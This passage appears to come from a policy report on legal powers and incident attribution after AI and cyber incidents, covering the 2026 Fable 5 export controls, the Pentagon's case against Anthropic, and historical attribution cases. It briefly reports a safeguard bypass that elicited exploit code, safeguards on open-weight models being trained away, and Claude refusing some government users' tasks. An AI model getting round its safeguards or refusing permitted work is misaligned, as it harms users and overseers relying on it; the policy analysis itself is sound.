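All of this requires a much weaker finding than IEEPA does. Officials have to judge that a technology could be dangerous in foreign hands, without having to show that a foreigner has done anything with it.

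### How the government forced Fable 5 offline

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order therefore gave an intelligence agency a formal role in overseeing frontier AI before there was an incident to attribute. Section 3(c) stated that nothing in Section 3 authorized mandatory licensing.

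A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

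At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, including foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

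The government argued that Anthropic left it no choice. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials thus accused an American developer of carelessness but responded with a law about foreigners.

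Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

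Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested, including its older Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere, and restricting one company's models did little to protect anyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the controls. However, officials had to decide within days, and a bypass of one safeguard can be a sign that others will fail.

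On June 26 the Commerce Department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and it also allowed access for foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the partners were American. The department lifted the remaining controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 was back online the next day.

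By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, dedicated staff, and computing power for research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. The formal controls lasted 18 days, but the commitments have no stated end date. Some of the commitments continued earlier cooperation, so we can't attribute all of them to the directive.

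### The lawyers' disagreement

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

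The second ground is a possible future foreign threat. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern, but the firm found no precedent for requiring a license for every foreigner in every country on that basis. The risk of diversion to Chinese spies doesn't explain well why officials would keep the model from a hospital in Canada.

Lawyers disagree most about whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter's legal grounds became public, separated three things that officials might have been trying to control:

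- **The model weights.** These fit the law best, but they never left Anthropic's servers. A control on them would have affected the company's foreign employees and not its ordinary users.
- **Dangerous outputs.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such outputs.
- **Any use of the model.** This is how Anthropic understood the directive, and it has the weakest legal support.

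In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Congress thinks existing law doesn't cover remote access. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, since lawmakers sometimes pass bills to settle a doubt about existing law.

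Rozenshtein still considered the government's authority plausible, and more plausible than its legal basis for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Just Security described "is informed" letters as a familiar tool but called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The government's case looks reasonable for the weights but much weaker for its worldwide restriction on use.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in late June, arguing that the directive went beyond the export control act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)). The department lifted the controls about a week later, which left a court little time to decide. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results by negotiating. If they choose to negotiate, judges will have few chances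 to decide what the law allows.

### Is this a licensing system?

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, a limit the government had requested. The government knew who the partners were. According to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials approved a broad launch on July 8. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, though it received no export control letter, at least publicly.

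The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that developers now need the president's permission in practice, even though Congress has passed no law requiring it and no rules have been published. It worries that a president could favor a company in which the president's family has invested. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, makes a similar argument. The paper cites the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof of its author's earlier prediction that the June 2 order would turn into an involuntary approval system.

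Some evidence weighs against calling it licensing. The government has publicly imposed export controls on only two models, both from a company it was already fighting in court, and it lifted the controls within three weeks. OpenAI described its limited release as a short-term step. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written in July, still called the new framework voluntary and warned that major developers might decline to take part.

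The promise not to require licenses protects developers less than it seems to. Section 3(c) limits only how people may read that section, and another part of the order preserves all of agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department's June 12 letter therefore did not contradict the order's text, though it did contradict the order's emphasis on voluntary cooperation.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't check what a developer risks by refusing. "De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Whether it is a lasting system depends on whether officials would use export controls against the next company that refuses.

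### What a purely domestic cause would open

If an American company's AI agent damaged American hospitals and nobody abroad was involved, the main emergency-style law available would be the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president collect information about industry and make companies fill government orders before those of other customers. The president wouldn't need a foreign threat to use it because, as the Mercatus Center points out, its definition of "national defense" includes homeland security and emergency preparedness.

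Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers of especially large models report on their training, security and safety tests (Bloomberg Law, *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight*, 2023). The Washington Times (2024) reported that a House committee was divided over whether this was an illegal abuse of power. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the dispute without settling it.

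After the hospital incident, a president could try to use the act to demand the developer's test results. The government might also order computing services for the hospitals and require the provider to fill that order before others. Banning the model under the act would be much harder, because Congress designed the act to help the government obtain things, not to keep them off the market. Congress also has to renew most of the act's powers periodically.

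| Legal power | What officials must find | What it could do after an AI incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEEPA | A threat with a substantial foreign source, and a declared emergency | Freeze foreign culprits' assets; block deals with foreign suppliers or customers |
| IEEPA, confiscation | Armed hostilities or a foreign attack, and the owner's involvement | Take the attackers' property in the United States |
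| Export controls | A danger if the technology reaches foreigners | Require a license for foreign access, which may force a complete shutdown |
| Defense Production Act | A need related to national defense, broadly defined | Demand information; give government orders priority |
| Computer crime law | A person broke into or damaged a computer illegally | Prosecute that person |

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum, describes the Defense Production Act and export controls as among the most promising existing tools, but concludes that a thorough system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

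### Does the law reward a foreign framing?

The main advantage of a foreign-threat finding is speed. The Commerce Department got an American product withdrawn in a single evening by describing a flaw in it as a danger in foreign hands. No law in the table's domestic rows offers an equally quick way to stop a model's release.

But the department did not need to accuse China of anything in June 2026, because its argument depended on foreign users. Nearly every popular model has users abroad, and Anthropic's staff included foreign nationals. Officials could therefore use the same argument about almost any model with dangerous abilities, whether a spy, a thief, a careless engineer or the model itself had caused the latest incident. This supports the view that existing legal powers matter more than attribution.

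Attribution would matter more in a legal fight. If investigators had caught Chinese military intelligence using Fable 5 to write malware, the second ground in the June 12 letter would have been stronger, at least for users in China. That finding would also have given the president a plausible basis for declaring an emergency under IEEPA and sanctioning the people involved.

How useful it is to blame a foreign actor may therefore depend on how courts and Congress treat remote access. If a court decides that using a model over the internet is not an export, the Commerce Department will lose its quickest way to cut off ordinary users, and a president who wants to act without Congress will have more reason to look for a foreign threat. If Congress enacts the Remote Access Security Act, officials will have firmer authority to restrict foreign access without blaming anyone.

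## Can courts and legislatures check an attribution that rests on secret evidence?

To use IEEPA, a president has to find that a foreign threat exists, but does not have to publish the evidence. Judges and members of Congress can sometimes see more of the evidence than the public can, but they have rarely stopped a president from acting on secret evidence at the time. Courts have, however, made officials share unclassified evidence and have sometimes rejected the officials' reasoning.

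### Why officials keep evidence secret

Intelligence agencies want to protect sources (the people who give them information), methods (how they collect it) and access, such as a hidden foothold in a foreign network. If an agency publishes an intercepted message, the sender will stop using that channel, and the agency may miss the next attack.

Secrecy also makes an accusation less convincing. In November 2014, hackers wiped computers at the film studio Sony Pictures and leaked employees' emails. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. On December 19 the FBI blamed North Korea. It cited internet addresses linked to the country and similarities to earlier North Korean malware, but said it had to withhold some evidence to protect "sensitive sources and methods."

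Several security researchers were unconvinced, because attackers can copy code and route their traffic through other people's computers. One company, Norse, suspected a group that included a former Sony employee. In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, added that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their real IP addresses, and that only North Koreans used those addresses. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. If so, the most persuasive evidence came from the agency's access to those networks, which was what officials least wanted to reveal.

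Despite these doubts, President Obama used IEEPA to authorize new sanctions on January 2, two weeks after the accusation, and by then no court had examined the evidence.

In September 2018, the Justice Department released stronger public evidence when it unsealed a 179-page criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, an alleged North Korean government programmer. The FBI had used about 100 search warrants to examine roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and the complaint traced connections between Park and the accounts used against Sony. Investigators could publish this evidence because they had obtained it with warrants rather than by spying.

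Investigators could show a court much of the evidence about an AI incident without exposing a spy, because they can get a developer's logs with a subpoena or a warrant. They might still need secret intelligence to prove that a foreign government was involved.

### What judges see, and how hard they look

Judges defer to the executive on national security partly because the Constitution gives the president much of the responsibility for defense, and partly because judges have less experience predicting threats. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* contrasts this deference with a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it "seems to have been contrived." The article argues that judges should defer when the military chooses its tools, but should compare the stated reason with the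 evidence when officials use a security law to punish someone.

Deference and secrecy are separate problems, because a judge can see all the evidence and still decline to question an official's conclusion. A judge can also read classified evidence without the accused or their lawyers present. This lets the judge check whether the evidence exists, but the defense cannot point out, for example, that the malware is for sale online or that a log has the wrong time zone.

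Under a 1980 law, a judge can dismiss criminal charges if the defense needs classified information and the government will provide neither the information nor an adequate substitute. The government doesn't have to choose between disclosing evidence and risking dismissal when it imposes sanctions or bans a product, so secret evidence is more useful to the Treasury than to a prosecutor.

The last two rulings in this table concern the Pentagon's decision in March 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

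| Ruling | What the judges relied on | How far they tested the government's reasons | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ralls (2014) | The procedure officials had followed | They did not review whether the threat was real | Ralls, on access to unclassified evidence |
| Kaspersky (2018) | Public evidence | They asked whether Congress could reasonably see a risk | Government |
| TikTok (2025) | Public evidence; they set classified evidence aside | They asked whether substantial evidence supported Congress's prediction | Government |
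| Anthropic, California (August 2026) | Public evidence, including sworn statements | They compared the reasons with technical evidence and officials' own conduct | Anthropic, on most claims |
| Anthropic, Washington (September 2026) | The Pentagon's reasons and Anthropic's own admissions | They deferred to the Pentagon's assessment of the risk | Government |

President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell the wind farm projects it had bought near a Navy training site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Ralls had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. The company settled in 2015.

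Four years after the Ralls decision, the same court upheld a law banning federal agencies from using Kaspersky's software. Congress could act on the risk that Russia would exploit the company's products, without proof that Kaspersky had helped Russian spies. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it upheld the 2024 law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. It accepted that China might obtain Americans' data through the app, even if it had not yet done so. The government had submitted classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, but the justices based their decision on the public record.

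None of these rulings openly relied on secret evidence. The government won the Kaspersky and TikTok cases because judges accepted its predictions of harm, which are easier to defend than accusations about the past. After an AI incident, officials who can't prove that a company or a foreign state caused it might still persuade a court that the same company or state could cause the next one.

### Two courts disagree about Anthropic

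In the Anthropic cases, two courts disagreed about how closely to examine the Pentagon's official finding that the company was dangerous. The Pentagon did not blame Anthropic for an incident, and secret evidence was not the problem. The government filed its whole administrative record on the California court's public docket, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no filings marked as classified.

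The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company's challenges went to two courts.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's entire rationale as a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Anthropic submitted sworn statements that it can't access, change or shut down a model after the Pentagon deploys it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model first. The government offered no evidence against these statements. It relied instead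 on the risk of hidden flaws in new models and on its lack of trust in the company.

Judge Lin also compared the memo with what officials were doing at the time. In late February, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The day after the designation, the memo's author, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic's chief executive about their contract talks: "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

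On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result by two votes to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found "ample support" for the exclusion. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute about an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

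Judge Lin had considered what appear to be some of the same events and found them much less alarming. In one, the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned how Claude was being used, but the chief executive told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

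The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person." The appeals judges decided that the second law doesn't require a hostile motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes them as writing that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*." CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, also quotes Judge Karen Henderson's dissent, in which she argues that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who use deception.

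Under the majority's interpretation, the Pentagon might be able to exclude a developer's models for failing to do what it wanted, without deciding whether the cause was sabotage, carelessness or a deliberate safety measure. That could matter a lot when nobody can establish why an AI agent misbehaved.

The different wording can't explain the whole disagreement. The appeals judges thought Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, rather than its opinions, had led to the exclusion. They also thought the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. Anthropic (2026) told them in its brief that it received the written determination on March 19, 15 days after the notice. The law allows officials to delay notice in urgent cases.

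The war with Iran probably made the judges more cautious. When the same panel refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during an active conflict.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, makes a good argument for deference: a supplier embedded in military systems shouldn't have a private veto over lawful operations. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. But she rejected a much broader punishment, including Hegseth's order that no military contractor do any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law authorized that order. In MLex's *US judges back Anthropic in challenge to risk designation* (2026), 149 former judges argue that invoking national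 security doesn't remove the need for ordinary judicial review.

Having two laws also gave the Pentagon two chances to designate Anthropic a risk. A week after the California ruling, Michael announced that the company was still designated, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The Washington designation may not be final either. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree, because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

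### What Congress could check before two wars

Congress can demand classified briefings and refuse to grant new powers. It had both options before it authorized force in Vietnam and Iraq.

| | Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | Iraqi weapons, 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What officials told members | North Vietnam had attacked American ships twice without provocation | Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program |
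| What members could check | Officials' testimony, but not the full set of intercepted messages | A classified estimate of more than 90 pages, including dissents |
| Time before the vote | Three days after the reported second attack | About ten days after the estimate |
| House and Senate votes | 416–0 and 88–2 | 296–133 and 77–23 |
| Power granted | "All necessary measures" to repel attacks on US forces and prevent further aggression | Force against the threat from Iraq and to enforce UN resolutions |
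| Repealed | January 1971 | December 2025 |

North Vietnamese boats attacked the destroyer Maddox on August 2, 1964. A second attack, reported on August 4, almost certainly never happened. The American commander at the scene soon expressed doubts about it and suggested a full evaluation before any further action. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara did not tell Congress about those doubts. He also falsely told senators that the Navy knew nothing about South Vietnamese raids on the North's coast.

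Officials relied heavily on intercepted messages to argue that North Vietnam had attacked American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin on August 4, 1964. In a study declassified in 2005, the National Security Agency historian Robert Hanyok found that the agency had withheld most of the relevant intercepts from policymakers, and that those it did pass on made an attack look more likely. Members of Congress couldn't have discovered this from the evidence officials chose to show them. The administration had drafted a resolution months earlier, and the supposed attack helped it pass.

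In 2002, members of Congress could have learned much more than they did. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and Energy Department experts doubted that aluminum tubes Iraq had bought were meant for enriching uranium. The classified intelligence estimate included both dissents, but the public version left out many caveats. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past its five-page summary.

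Reading the whole estimate might not have been enough for members of Congress to judge it. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the estimate's major judgments were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. To find this out in 2002, members would have needed the original reports and time to question the analysts.

The 2002 authorization for the use of force against Iraq stayed in effect long after inspectors had found no weapons stockpiles there, and the Trump administration cited it when it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020. The authorization concerned war rather than control over technology, but if Congress granted a new power over AI after a mistaken attribution, officials could similarly find other uses for it.

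Legislators can check an attribution when they have enough time and access. In 2020, more than three years after the original assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election, the Senate Intelligence Committee published its full bipartisan review and called the finding well constructed. Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee had accepted that Russia interfered, but criticized the analysis of what President Putin wanted. Even with classified access, members agreed more readily on who had acted than on why.

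### A minimum standard for public accusations

Another way to limit secrecy is to make governments publish more evidence when they accuse someone. In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), the law professor Kristen Eichensehr proposes that international law require governments that publicly blame another state for a cyberattack to provide enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the accusation. A government could still choose not to make a public accusation, and if it made one, it wouldn't have to publish all its evidence or prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt.

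On its own, the 2018 White House statement on NotPetya would fail this test because it contained no evidence. The criminal complaint against Park would probably pass. Anthropic's 2025 report blaming Chinese state-sponsored hackers gave outsiders little to check, but the rule would apply only to states, not to companies.

The American and British governments have argued that international law doesn't require them to reveal the evidence behind an attribution. They worry about losing sources. A strict disclosure rule might also lead governments to make fewer accusations, leaving the public with less information. The rule would apply only to public accusations, so a government could still retaliate in secret. Outsiders may be able to confirm which computers an attacker used, but not who gave the orders.

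These are good reasons not to require full disclosure, but weaker reasons to publish nothing, since governments can often release malware samples or evidence obtained through warrants without revealing their best intelligence.

### An independent investigator

RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (2017) proposes a consortium of technical and policy experts, mainly from companies and universities, that would investigate major cyberattacks and publish its findings. It would exclude governments so that people could trust its independence. Microsoft has proposed a similar body modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

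The main objection is that a body without government members would lack access to government intelligence, and often the power to obtain evidence from victims and suspects. If governments did share classified evidence, they could choose what to share, as the US government did with Congress in 1964. Companies might also hesitate to blame a government that buys their products.

Chemical weapons investigations suggest that an independent body can work, but that it needs protection from the accused state's allies. In 2017, a joint team from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed Syria for a sarin attack. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal in the Security Council. OPCW members then voted to create their own team, which no single country could veto. In 2020, the new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017.

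An AI investigator would depend more on companies than on intelligence agencies for evidence, as METR depended on OpenAI when it reviewed the Hugging Face attack. Senator Markey's proposed board would have subpoena power, which would reduce that dependence. But the board would be American, so other countries might not trust its judgment about an American developer.

### Who can challenge the finding

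Secrecy helps the executive most when the executive can act before anyone has checked the evidence. Congress authorized force three days after the reported second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin and took more than six years to repeal the authorization. A court can move faster than Congress did in repealing it, but officials can withdraw a measure before judges rule on it, as they did with the June 2026 export controls on Fable 5.

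Courts have been most willing to resist the government when the target could obtain the government's reasons and had evidence of its own. Anthropic could explain what it could technically do to a deployed model, and the government had no rebuttal in the California case. A developer accused of causing an AI incident would often be in a similar position, because it would have the logs.

A foreign government accused of the same incident is unlikely to sue in an American court, and the hackers it allegedly hired would risk arrest if they appeared in one. Unless the U.S. response also hurts an American company or another party able to sue, a judge may never examine the attribution. Officials can therefore expect less scrutiny from the courts when they blame a foreign state than when they blame a domestic developer, even if their evidence is weaker.

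## Which institutions gain when criminals are blamed?

Blaming criminals for an incident should favor the police, prosecutors and criminal courts. The 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline is a good test of this because the FBI blamed a criminal group within three days. The Justice Department gained influence, but a transport regulator gained more control over private companies, and the military also went after ransomware gangs.

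### The Colonial Pipeline attack

On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on its computers and shut down a 5,500-mile pipeline between Texas and New Jersey as a precaution. The pipeline supplied nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast (Croft, 2021, *Ransomware gangs show their growing reach after U.S. pipeline is shut down*). The attackers had entered the company's office network through an old account that needed only a password, but Colonial had no sign that they had reached the pipeline's controls. Many gas stations ran out of fuel before the pipeline restarted on May 12.

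NTD's *FBI Confirms DarkSide Ransomware Behind Colonial Pipeline Cyberattack* (2021) reports that the Transportation Department declared an emergency in 17 states on Sunday. This first emergency measure came before the FBI named a culprit on Monday.

The FBI (2021) said only that "the Darkside ransomware" was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack, which identified the software but not the people who had used it. DarkSide supplied its malware to other criminals for a share of the ransom. Bloomberg's *Colonial Hacker Group Seeks to Shift Blame for Ransomware* (2021) reported that the group hinted one of these affiliates had carried out the attack. The headline of Good Morning America's *FBI says Russian hackers responsible for cyberattack on fuel pipeline* (2021) mentioned Russia, although the FBI's statement didn't.

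Colonial had already paid about 75 bitcoin, then worth $4.4 million. On June 7 the Justice Department announced that it had seized 63.7 of them under a judge's warrant, without publicly naming anyone. That was 85% of the coins, but they were worth only about half what Colonial had paid because the price of bitcoin had fallen. The analysis company Elliptic identified the seized coins as the affiliate's share. Investigators had followed the payments through bitcoin's public records, and the FBI had the key to the wallet where the coins ended up, though it didn't explain how it got the key.

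### What each agency gained

| Institution | Gain | Timing | Did it depend on blaming criminals? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department | A ransomware task force and central tracking of cases | April and June 2021 | Yes, but the task force came before the attack |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | The first binding cybersecurity rules for pipelines | May and July 2021 | Probably not |
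| CISA | Mandatory incident reports from critical infrastructure companies | Law in March 2022; rule still pending in November 2026 | No |
| Cyber Command | An acknowledged role against ransomware gangs | December 2021 | No, it went beyond what the criminal label would suggest |

The Justice Department set up its ransomware task force a few weeks before the Colonial Pipeline attack, so the attack can't have been the reason for creating it. In June 2021 the department told prosecutors around the country to report ransomware cases to Washington, an arrangement it had previously used for terrorism cases. This gave headquarters more control over cases, but no new legal powers.

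TSA, best known for screening airline passengers, had been responsible for pipeline security for almost 20 years and had relied on voluntary guidelines. A 2018 GAO review found that its pipeline security staff was at one point one person. Three weeks after the shutdown, TSA ordered major pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours and to appoint a security coordinator available at all times. In July it also required specific defenses.

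TSA already had the legal authority to do all this. The shutdown gave it a reason to use that authority by showing that a private company with a weak login system could cut off fuel to much of the East Coast. That reason would have been at least as strong if Russian soldiers had stolen the password. After SolarWinds, too, which institution gained power depended more on the victim than on the culprit. Spies had broken into federal agencies, and CISA gained power over those agencies.

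TSA's rules have also been less permanent than a law. Operators complained that the July 2021 requirements were too rigid, and a year later TSA rewrote them to focus on results. TSA had to keep renewing the orders and did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024.

The 2022 reporting law had even less to do with who was to blame. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces it to concerns raised by the SolarWinds spying operation and the criminal attack on Colonial. Fears of Russian cyberattacks during the invasion of Ukraine made the law more urgent. Companies it covers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, regardless of who attacked them.

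More than five years after the Colonial Pipeline attack, most private companies still don't have to report cyber incidents to CISA, because the agency hasn't issued its final rule. It published a draft in April 2024, and many of the comments asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork. CISA then missed its legal deadline of October 2025. The final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

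### The military and the gangs

Cyber Command had attacked a criminal network before the Colonial Pipeline attack. In October 2020, The Washington Post reported that Cyber Command had disrupted TrickBot, a network of hijacked computers that officials feared criminals would use to spread ransomware during the election. A year later, the newspaper reported that a foreign government had hacked the servers of REvil, a gang that had attacked the meat company JBS, and that Cyber Command had then diverted traffic from the gang's website.

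In December 2021 General Nakasone, the head of Cyber Command, acknowledged to The New York Times that the military had acted against ransomware groups. He said that nine months earlier, the government had seen ransomware as a problem for law enforcement. The culprits were still criminals, so the change came from the damage to fuel and food supplies.

Most of the 2018 changes to Cyber Command's powers applied regardless of the target, so the criminal label didn't stop the military from acting. But the label didn't give the military a say over American companies, and the FBI still led the investigations.

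Since then, officials have moved further toward treating ransomware as a security threat, so the police and the military can both claim responsibility for pursuing the same criminals. President Biden's 2023 cybersecurity strategy described ransomware as a threat to national security. The FBI's strategy, published in September 2026, discusses ransomware groups alongside state-sponsored hackers when explaining how the bureau "defends the homeland in cyberspace."

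### Gangs that a state shelters

Three days after the Colonial shutdown, Biden said US intelligence had no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but there was evidence that the attackers or their ransomware were in Russia. He said Russia therefore had "some responsibility to deal with this," accusing Moscow of failing to police its own territory.

A government that ignores a gang is less responsible than one that gives it orders, but outsiders may find it hard to tell the two apart. The US Treasury said in 2019 that the leader of the Russian cybercrime group Evil Corp had also worked for Russia's security service. Euronews' *How transnational mafiosi became the new generals of hybrid warfare* (2025) reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, has described gangsters and "hostile state-actors such as Russia and Belarus" working together.

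When American officials blame a criminal gang, they can indict it, sanction it under IEEPA, ask its government to arrest its members, or send Cyber Command to disrupt its servers, all without having to prove that a state ordered the attack. Calling the attackers criminals also leaves room for diplomacy. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, and a US official said that one of them was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. Russia would have found it much harder to make those arrests if the United States had blamed the Russian army. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the cooperation soon ended.

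### When criminals exploit an AI model

AI complicates criminal cases because the developer may be able to stop the misuse without anyone catching the criminals. RAND tested how officials might respond in three exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 officials in each country played cabinet members. The officials knew from the start that the culprits were criminals, so they didn't have to work out whether to blame China or a rogue AI, as the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise did.

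In the first turn, criminals used a fictional model called FlowGPT for large numbers of cyberattacks. The government had publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer, which gave officials a company to pressure. They discussed restricting access to the model, among other proposals. But acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed a product it failed to oversee, and could damage an important national business. Officials also could not independently judge how dangerous the model was, so they depended on assessments from the developer, which had an interest in playing down the risk.

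In the second turn, a competing open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards became available. Officials lost most of their leverage, because pressure on FlowGPT's developer would no longer keep those abilities away from criminals. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, explains that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that users can get around its safeguards, for example by training it further. Officials could still protect power stations and hospitals, simulate attacks to find weaknesses, and share intelligence with allies.

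| | FlowGPT | Open-weight competitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict access | Possible, at a political and economic cost | Very difficult after release |
| Monitor misuse | The developer can, and may share what it finds | Much harder |
| Get information | Through funding and government contracts | From victims, investigators and independent tests |
| Protect likely targets | Useful | Essential |

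Officials talked more about the developer, infrastructure and allies than about catching the criminals, which Shamir and colleagues don't list among the issues that dominated the discussions. This suggests that the police don't necessarily take charge when criminals are to blame, although a scenario about AI policy, played by people in cabinet roles, was always likely to lead away from policing. Officials also saw the crisis as an opportunity to get money and political support for lasting changes, so they expected institutions to gain even though they already knew who the culprits were.

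### The attacks of autumn 2026

The real attacks of autumn 2026 looked more like RAND's second turn. On November 3, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more software flaws than before. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

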